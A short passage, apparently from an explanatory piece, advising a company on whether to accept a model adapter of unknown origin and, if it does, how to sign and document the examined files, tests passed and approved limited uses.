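If the company can neither retrain the adapter nor tolerate the remaining risk, it should reject the file. If it accepts the adapter for a limited task, such as drafting letters that an employee checks against the claim before sending, it should sign the exact files it examined and record that their origin is unknown, which tests they passed and which uses it approved. Without that record, a colleague may later take the signature as evidence that somebody knew where the adapter came from.
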